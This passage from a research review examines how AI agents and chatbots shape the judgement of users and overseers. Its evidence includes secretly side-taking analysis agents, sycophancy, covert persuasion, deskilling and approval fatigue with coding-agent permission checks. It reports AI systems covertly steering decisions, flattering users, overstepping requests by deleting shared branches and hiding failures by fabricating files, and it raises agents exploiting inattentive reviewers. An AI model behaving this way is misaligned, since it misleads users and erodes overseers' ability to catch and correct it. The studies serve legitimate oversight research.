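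The analysts seem to have kept control of the decision that the board would act on, but they already had an estimate and a threshold by the time they reached it. An analyst whose method showed a gain of 6 per cent has little reason to recommend ending the service, whatever the agent recommends. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether analysts would recommend rolling out or discontinuing the service, knowing only what the agent had favoured on the four earlier decisions. They were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

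The 82 per cent figure is rough, because four coin flips have sixteen possible combinations and 50 analysts gave only about three people for each. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for human review because a rule requiring a person to approve the final recommendation would have protected the decision on which the agent had the least direct influence, but not the four decisions that largely determined it.

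### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. If someone asks why you compared changes instead of levels, a proper answer is a fact about the farms, not "the agent suggested it". Doctors defending a treatment don't usually name the lecturer who taught it to them either. But this is a problem for the report's readers because, as Turner points out, an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered. A colleague checking for mistakes wouldn't find any, because neither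 option was a mistake.

People have trouble noticing this kind of influence without AI too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. The analysts in the trial only left the AI agent out of their explanations, without denying its influence.

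新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling the result classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts could have challenged any of them. They didn't know, though, that a coin flip had decided which side it would argue for.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a program to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, the program credited users with about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 per cent of decisions about how to carry them out. The trial casts some doubt on how independently users made those decisions. Transcripts record only what each side wrote, so counting who made each decision doesn't measure how much the agent contributed to it. An analyst who types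 "use yield per hectare" may have planned to all along or may have just read three paragraphs from the agent in its favour. Most of the sessions were also software work, in which users often arrive knowing what they want.

### Better work, and less independent

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. The analysts who worked without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65.

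This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because people were not randomly assigned to use the agent. Those who declined may have been less skilled or less careful, and the 55 per cent figure represents only six of 11 people. But the gap is large, and it would be surprising if the agent had nothing to do with it. A cooperative that wanted a competent analysis would be right to prefer one made with the agent, though someone other than the analyst would have settled most of the open questions in it.

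KIberblick lists other limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, which ordinary agents aren't told to do. The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, as good practice requires, but only after 17 participants had started.

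The instruction to take sides probably made the agent more persistent than usual. But even when the researchers ran it with no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An ordinary agent may therefore influence each analyst less, but it pushes them all in the same direction. In the trial, coin flips decided the agent's side, so its influence roughly cancelled out across the 50 analysts. If ten teams consult the same model about a real policy and reach the same conclusion, a government could mistake one set of assumptions for ten independent opinions. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

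Human analysts have biases too. In an earlier project, many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and a later reanalysis found that the researchers' beliefs about the question affected their estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) repeated the exercise with two coding agents and gave them an anti-immigration belief in their instructions. The agents' average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Giving such work to agents might therefore remove one source of bias while making everyone depend on the agents' defaults.

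Neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence in the coin-flip trial, though with 50 people the trial could have detected only a large difference. Experts did better in a smaller study by Ma and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

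The two findings are compatible, because an expert can spot the error in an invalid solution but has no error to spot when both options are sound. In that case, expertise may even make the agent's argument easier to accept, because the expert can see that it is correct.

### Assistants that suggest the next sentence

Researchers had found a similar effect on opinions several years earlier, with a much weaker model. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts. It also shifted the opinions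 participants reported in a survey they took afterwards without the assistant.

The effect on the posts is unsurprising, because people who accept the assistant's suggestions will include some of its opinions. The survey result is more interesting, and one possible explanation is that people tend to treat an argument they have just written, even with help, as their own view.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with more than 2,500 people and subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that its suggestions were slanted. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. Some participants read similar suggestions as a fixed text instead, and their attitudes moved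 less. So the arguments alone don't seem to account for all of the effect, although people may pay less attention to a fixed text than to a sentence that appears while they are writing.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study Banks cited, Cheng and colleagues examined how readily leading models affirm their users. They also ran experiments on how this agreement affects people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily took their side or did not.

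After one conversation with the flattering chatbot, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Who was right in a quarrel is usually a judgement call, so the researchers relied on random assignment, as the coin-flip trial did. Unlike in that trial, the user brings the opinion and the chatbot strengthens it. Someone who asks three friends about a quarrel may hear from one that they behaved badly, which a flattering chatbot would not tell them.

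AI seems to affect political opinions differently. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people talked to an AI system that tried to make them either more or less sure of their views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that an AI could increase it. This may be because people have already heard most of the arguments for their own political views, but haven't yet heard anyone else's opinion on a recent personal quarrel.

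Users are also poor at recognising advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had AI advisers counsel 233 people on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers secretly promoted an option that the researchers had designed to be worse, and one of the inferior products didn't exist. These advisers raised the odds of people preferring the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial decisions, 86.8 per cent of people who consulted one kind of misaligned adviser called it helpful, as did 78.9 per cent of those who consulted the other kind, which also used established influence tactics. The figure for the honest adviser was 97.5 per cent. A company that judged its advice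 by customer ratings might not find this difference alarming.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Experiments show what AI can do to people under chosen conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often those conditions occur. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) looked for signs of harm in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving method to find conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or take actions they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. For example, a chatbot might keep confirming a user's unfounded belief that a neighbour is spying on them.

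About 76 in every 100,000 conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Conversations in which the harm seemed to have occurred were rarer than those in which it might. Software development and similar technical work made up about 40 per cent of conversations and carried very little risk.

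Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The risk in any one conversation is tiny, but a newspaper that misled 76,000 readers a day would face serious questions. The figures count conversations rather than people, so they can't show whether a few users return to the same delusion every night or many have one bad conversation each. Transcripts also can't show what users believed a week later.

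The study also measured something different from what happened to the analysts. It probably would not have counted an honest argument for a defensible statistical method, made in a technical conversation, as a distortion. A low rate of severe harm is therefore good evidence that chatbots seldom drive people into delusion, but it reveals little about how often they settle people's judgement calls.

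### Open and hidden persuasion in politics

Political scientists have been measuring AI persuasion for longer and with much larger samples. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and the Claude models were the most persuasive. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes another set of experiments, in which conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and even people with strong party loyalties shifted.

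In all these experiments, the AI tried to persuade people about a subject they had come to discuss. A more worrying possibility is that an assistant could slip a political slant into everyday help over months, without users noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. The chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

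This is strong evidence that small doses of slanted text do not necessarily add up to a large change. A likely reason is that someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has little interest in an aside about economic policy and may never raise the subject. Hidden influence can still be strong. The agent's instructions were also hidden in the coin-flip trial, and its influence was very large. But that agent advised analysts on the decision they had to make next, and they often had no settled view, whereas people usually already have an opinion on economic policy.

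The experiment tested eight weeks of interjected argument on one policy, so the result also doesn't cover every kind of slant. For example, an assistant might leave out a policy option whenever users asked about the subject directly, which is closer to what an unbalanced research tool would do. Habits of work may also take longer than eight weeks to form.

### Good reasons or deference

An AI can change someone's opinion without harming them, as a good teacher does. It matters whether the person was persuaded, meaning they changed their mind because of a reason they understood, or deferred, meaning they went along because the AI said so. Someone who was persuaded can test the reason and will drop the view if it turns out to be false, which someone who deferred can't do. The distinction is practical for human review, because a reviewer who defers adds no second opinion, while one who weighs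 the AI's reasons has at least checked them.

Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent persuaded their analysts or the analysts went along with it and then needed a justification, because analysts would repeat the agent's arguments in either case. A further trial could separate the two by having some agents state a preference without reasons. If analysts followed those agents just as often, the arguments would not explain why they followed the agent.

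Experiments that keep a message the same and change only its supposed source can better show how much the source matters. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes one with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points. It made no difference whether the messages were labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels, so people were probably not deferring to one source more than the other. Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, persuaded people little more than a single generic message did. Both results suggest that much of the political effect comes from the message's content.

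The Greek teachers who corrected a grade proposed by a colleague or an AI system are a contrasting case. The grade came without an argument, so a teacher who left it too low could not have been persuaded by reasons. Labelling the harsh grade as an AI system's also made teachers correct it less. That looks much more like deference, or at least a lack of effort that the label encouraged. The writing experiments fall somewhere in between, since similar arguments had more effect when they came as suggestions than when people just read them.

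Sabour and colleagues designed one option in their experiment to be best, so they could see that people were moving away from it. Good reasons therefore can't explain the change. But people may have been persuaded by bad reasons, such as invented facts about a product, and the experiment can't distinguish that from blind trust.

Even if good reasons persuaded all the analysts in the coin-flip trial, the result would still be uncomfortable, because a coin flip determined which arguments each analyst would hear. The agent's arguments were honest and the options were defensible, so an analyst who found the arguments convincing was not making an error. A judge who heard only the prosecution might also be convinced by sound arguments, which is why courts have a second lawyer to argue the other side. The analysts had to think of the opposing arguments themselves or ask the agent for them. According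 to KIberblick, in 39 per cent of decisions they neither took a position of their own nor asked about the alternatives.

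## What long use does to the people who oversee AI

The analysts in the coin-flip trial worked with their agent for about an hour, and most experiments on automation bias are also short. But a radiologist may check the same software every working day for ten years. Over that time their skills could weaken, because someone who reads fewer hard scans unaided, or writes less code, gets less practice at the work they are supposed to check. Engineers noticed this problem in factories and cockpits decades before anyone supervised a language model.

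### The ironies of automation

By the early 1980s, computers ran many industrial plants in normal conditions, while operators watched and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement deprives operators of what they need for the work it leaves them:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest.
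2. The operator stops practising routine control.
3. Skills fade without practice, and the operator also loses track of what the plant is doing.
4. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over, usually because something unusual is wrong.
5. The operator therefore needs more skill than before, at a moment when they have less.

Experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the process may perform like a beginner. If the temperature then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a correction.

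Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge gives the example of a subject the reader passed an exam in at school and hasn't thought about since. People gain a working knowledge of a plant mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons about rare faults are a poor substitute for running it.

Even just monitoring the computer is difficult. The company installed it because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Good automation can also hide a slow failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without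 noticing what they are.

The paper is a few pages long and relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Its argument fits the junior pilots of Flight 447 well but the radiologist less well. A radiologist who studies each scan before looking at the software's box is still practising, so steps 2 and 3 don't follow. The argument is strongest where the machine does the task instead of the person.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have learned those skills.

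### Losing track and losing skill

One of the two losses in step 3 of Bainbridge's argument is the operator's grasp of what is going on, which researchers now call situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the concept. It means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and, in Endsley's account, anticipating what will happen next. For a programmer whose AI agent proposes to delete a folder, that means knowing what the folder contains, why the agent would delete it and what will stop working without it.

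People can lose situation awareness in minutes and recover it fairly quickly. A programmer who makes coffee while an agent changes twelve files loses track of the work but is no worse at programming, and will catch up by reading the changes. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Skill takes much longer to fade and to rebuild. Someone who hasn't written code for years might follow everything an agent did and still not see that it was wrong.

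An employer can test whether a reviewer missed an error through lack of awareness or lack of skill by giving them more time. If they then find the error, they probably lacked awareness, and a slower pace or a better display might be enough. If they still can't find it, they need practice.

### Doctors who worked without AI again

Deskilling means losing an ability by letting a machine do the work. The best-known evidence for it in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark likely growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after they began using it routinely. According to Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, the detection rate in these unaided procedures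 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, which would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000.

This was an observational study at several centres, so it can't show that the software caused the fall. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients left for unaided procedures would have had fewer. The workload may also have changed. Researchers could rule out such explanations by randomly choosing some doctors to go on working without the software over the same months.

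Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. That habit might disappear after a week without the software. The result would still matter to a hospital that never turns the software off, because its doctors have to find any growth the software misses unaided.

### Skills that people never acquire

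Students and junior staff may never acquire the basic abilities that experienced staff risk losing. Riva and colleagues call this failure during training "never-skilling". The evidence on this is better, since researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code), some with AI and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50 per cent and the other group about 67 per cent, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would beat one from the AI group about 70 per cent of the time. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to learn more, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been keener to learn.

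A larger experiment in the same review, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, shows how easily a teacher could miss the problem. Students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on the language model GPT-4 got practice grades 48 per cent higher than students without it. In an exam without the tutor, they scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this loss.

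Other experiments found that people learned from AI. A general-purpose chatbot raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. When a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support workers, they resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and they kept part of that gain when the system was down. The company had trained the assistant on text from its best performers, so newer workers saw good examples as they worked.

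A three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers is closer to a future overseer's situation. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average. A partner who read only the assisted drafts might conclude that the juniors were catching up in skill.

Brain scans have attracted more public attention than any of this but are weaker evidence about skill. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of a small sample of people while they wrote essays. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as initial evidence that people have much lower brain connectivity when they write with a language model. In a small sample, a few unusual people can change the result. Lower connectivity could also just mean that people were doing less of the writing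 themselves. A test of whether they have become worse writers would need to look at essays they write later without help.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

AI agents combine both problems, because the user hands over the work and must also oversee it. Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. When the requests keep coming, people can develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

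Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in a hundred deserved refusal.

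Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

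The company was using these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it stood to benefit if the human reviewers did badly. The testers had no project of their own to protect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But the overall result is so low that more careful testers could have done several times better and still missed most of the commands.

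Many users had already stopped reviewing. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had turned permission checks off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This is probably safer on average, but it is also very close to what Bainbridge described. A user who has approved nothing all afternoon suddenly has to judge an agent that keeps trying actions the checker blocks. In the experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through.

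Anthropic was more cautious in the earlier article. At that time, its checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, such as deleting shared copies of code when asked to "clean up old branches". The company wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still advises users to review risky changes to live systems themselves, which they can do only if they are still able to review such changes well.

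### The plan as a stand-in for the work

People who can't check every step of an agent's work look for something quicker to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Some also took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, or treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

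Concentrating on the plan makes sense because a plan is short and mistakes are easier to fix before the agent has acted on them. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they were evidently still reading the plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers put extra effort into planning to reduce the supervision needed later.

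But an agent may meet an obstacle at step seven and do something that wasn't in the plan. One developer in that study called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Someone has to compare the agent's actions with the plan to find out whether it kept to it, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Tests have a similar weakness, because they only cover problems that somebody anticipated.

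*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the shortcuts fail. One of the researchers, Pattie Maes, argued for software agents in the 1997 debates with Shneiderman. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote faulty code that failed the checks, and sometimes wrote faulty code that passed them. The researchers recorded clicks, eye movements and heart rate, and asked participants how confident they were.

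Participants readily noticed the errors that made the checks fail, but they often missed silent errors while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code, but with general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Some saw evidence of the defect and misread it. Neither asking people whether they were paying attention nor counting their clicks would have revealed the problem.

The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that a fake citation "snapped me out of it", and another that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Several had chosen not to check work that didn't matter much, which is a reasonable use of their time. One admitted that when busy they might not notice they had stopped checking.

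Expertise seems to help when people use it, as the experts did in Ma and colleagues' think-aloud study. But that study covered a single test, so it can't show whether those experts would keep examining an agent's output after years of delegating.

In the 400,000 or so Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, expertise mattered most when something had gone wrong. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of experts' sessions still ended in a verified success, compared with 4 per cent of novices'. Experts also delegated more work per instruction, with each instruction leading to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for novices. The people with the most skill to lose therefore handed over the most work at a time. Anthropic used a model to rate both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the figures are approximate.

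The same data are somewhat reassuring about deskilling. Novices reached a verified success in 15 per cent of all their sessions, while intermediate and more skilled users did so in 28 to 33 per cent. An expert who slipped to an intermediate level might therefore lose little on ordinary tasks, while a beginner who stayed a novice would miss out on much more. Never-skilling therefore looks like the bigger risk.

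### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research on automation and newer research on agents to claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than a person can follow, so users take shortcuts and approve it quickly. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting mistakes. They then become worse at overseeing the agent, and if developers train the next model on their approvals, that model may be harder to oversee.

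The evidence for these steps varies a good deal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve dangerous actions without noticing | Measured with planted commands |
| They notice less as requests pile up | Measured, but by comparing different people |
| Beginners learn less when AI does the work | Measured in randomised experiments, though others found gains |
| Experienced people lose skill | Suggested by the colonoscopy study and by people's own reports |
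| This loss makes them worse at overseeing agents | Conjectured |
| Their approvals make later agents harder to oversee | Conjectured |

Riva and colleagues note that most of the research covers minutes to weeks. To test the fifth step, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and occasionally plant errors in their agents' work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists a related hypothesis for future research, that demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand. It is also possible that developers find supervision demanding because they don't understand the code.

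The slogan would also be more accurate as "delegation degrades the overseer," because most of these studies measured what happens when people let a machine do a task. Overseeing a machine carefully can be good practice. A radiologist who investigates every disagreement with the software, for example, may become a better radiologist. With agents, though, delegation and oversight go together, because people use an agent to avoid doing the work themselves.

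The final step would make the decline self-reinforcing. If training on careless approvals favours plans that are easy to skim, the next user will find it even harder to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In this case the model would score well because the person scoring it wasn't checking carefully.

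Careless approval isn't enough to start the spiral, however. If users approve 97 per cent of requests whatever the requests contain, their approvals carry almost no information, and training on them can't push an agent far in any direction. Users would have to approve easy plans more often than thorough ones. Suppose alert users approve 80 per cent of thorough plans and 40 per cent of vague, confident ones, while tired users approve 80 per cent of thorough plans and 95 per cent of vague ones. If *t* is the share of reviews by tired users, vague plans win more approval when:

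40(1 − *t*) + 95*t* > 80

With these invented figures, training would favour vague plans only if tired users did nearly three-quarters of the reviews (*t* above about 0.73). Plan approvals are a more likely source of trouble than permission requests, because users still reject many plans, which gives the developer a real signal to train on.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which would weaken the loop but remove a source of human correction. An agent could also learn which failures people overlook. They cite research in which agents concealed failures from users, for example by fabricating files, and suggest that an agent could hide problems where it predicts its overseer won't look.

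### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will get used to agents, and learn when to trust them, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. They add that reports of lost concentration are already accumulating, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects.

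The last reply is weaker than it looks, because people can adapt without waiting for researchers, and some clearly have. The developers who moved their effort to the planning stage found a way to supervise with less reading. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude, found that people led 72 per cent of them, and that a distinct group asked the AI to explain and teach instead of just producing something. In the two game experiments of *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who thought aloud to the AI while playing Connect Four or Othello tended to play better than others when they played without it. Better players may just have more thoughts to share, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that developers learned more by asking for explanations.

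People can also adapt by overseeing less. Turning off permission checks is one way to adapt to approval fatigue, and it is sensible for someone working on a copy of the code that they can easily restore. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on time and fatigue. When a person's job is to notice that the agent has failed, it helps little that the two together are as capable as ever, though someone who accepts the extended-mind argument might say this means nothing has been lost.

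Whether people adapt well probably depends on how quickly they discover their mistakes. People learned to distrust some search results by clicking on them and finding rubbish. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants reacted in the same way to errors that made the checks fail. People learn nothing at the time from silent errors, such as tumours that nobody finds until years later, so experience alone may make them better at handling obvious failures but also more confident when failures are hidden.

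Adaptation also draws on skills that people already have. Thirteen of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, so most had learned to write code before agents could do it for them. Their shortcuts depend on a sense of which parts of a program are likely to go wrong. Programmers who have always worked with agents may copy the shortcuts without that sense. Bainbridge had a similar fear about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

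## Designs meant to keep human judgement active

If experience doesn't teach people to catch an AI system's hidden errors, changing the interface or the way work is organised might help. Researchers have tried making people think before they see the system's answer, giving them reasons for it, warning them about mistakes, and taking away the cases that the system handles well. Some of these measures are meant to return AI to the role of a tool, with the user supplying the judgement. Others are based on the assumption that this judgement is often missing, and reduce how much the work depends on it.

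### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept the system's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid hasty conclusions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom weigh each piece of advice and instead act on a general view of how good the system is. Interrupting people as they decide might make them consider the specific case.

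In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. On a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that had little. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately and some had no AI. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

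- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| On meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

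When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs were right more than three times as often as people who saw its suggestion immediately, though they would have done much better on those meals with no AI. Forcing made no clear difference to accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing group seems to have caught more bad advice partly by rejecting more good advice, which is worthwhile only if the errors avoided are more serious than the errors added.

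Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The evidence is mainly a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When asked whether they would like to use the designs often, people gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and the simpler designs 3.78, a gap that could be chance. They did find the forcing designs clearly more complex. A hospital that let its radiologists choose the software they found most pleasant to use might therefore end up with the version whose advice they check least.

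The researchers also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient to remove. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoy thinking clearly improved, from 2 to 11 per cent. The others went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

Forcing takes time on every case, including the many where the machine is right. A 30-second wait on each of 120 scans would add an hour to a radiologist's day. Answering first requires a full unaided reading, so the hospital would keep the software's value as a second reader but lose most of the time it saves. The button takes almost no time. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, though it was too small to rule out a difference.

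Answering first comes closest to making the software a tool again, because radiologists form their own judgement before it can influence them. Mitchell and colleagues add that this leaves a record. A hospital could use it to see how often radiologists changed their answers and whether the changes were right. But answering first gives limited protection on judgement calls, since some analysts in the coin-flip trial still changed sides. It also does little for a programmer using an AI agent, who would have to do the agent's work to have a first answer.

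### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations are meant to help a reviewer find an AI's mistakes, as a pupil's working helps a teacher, but the results have been disappointing. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. One reason, which Buçinca and colleagues draw from earlier research, is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says.

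Vasconcelos and colleagues were more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier. Suppose the software is wrong on one scan in 50 and a proper check takes three minutes. A radiologist who checks everything spends 150 minutes for each error the software makes. If an explanation cuts the check to ten seconds, that falls to about eight minutes, which a busy radiologist might think worthwhile. In experiments with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the AI's route was much easier than solving the maze alone.

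Many explanations don't make an AI's answer any easier to check. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Knowing that a feature lowered the estimate doesn't tell you whether the reduction was the right size. The researchers had altered the AI's data so that it was right only half the time.

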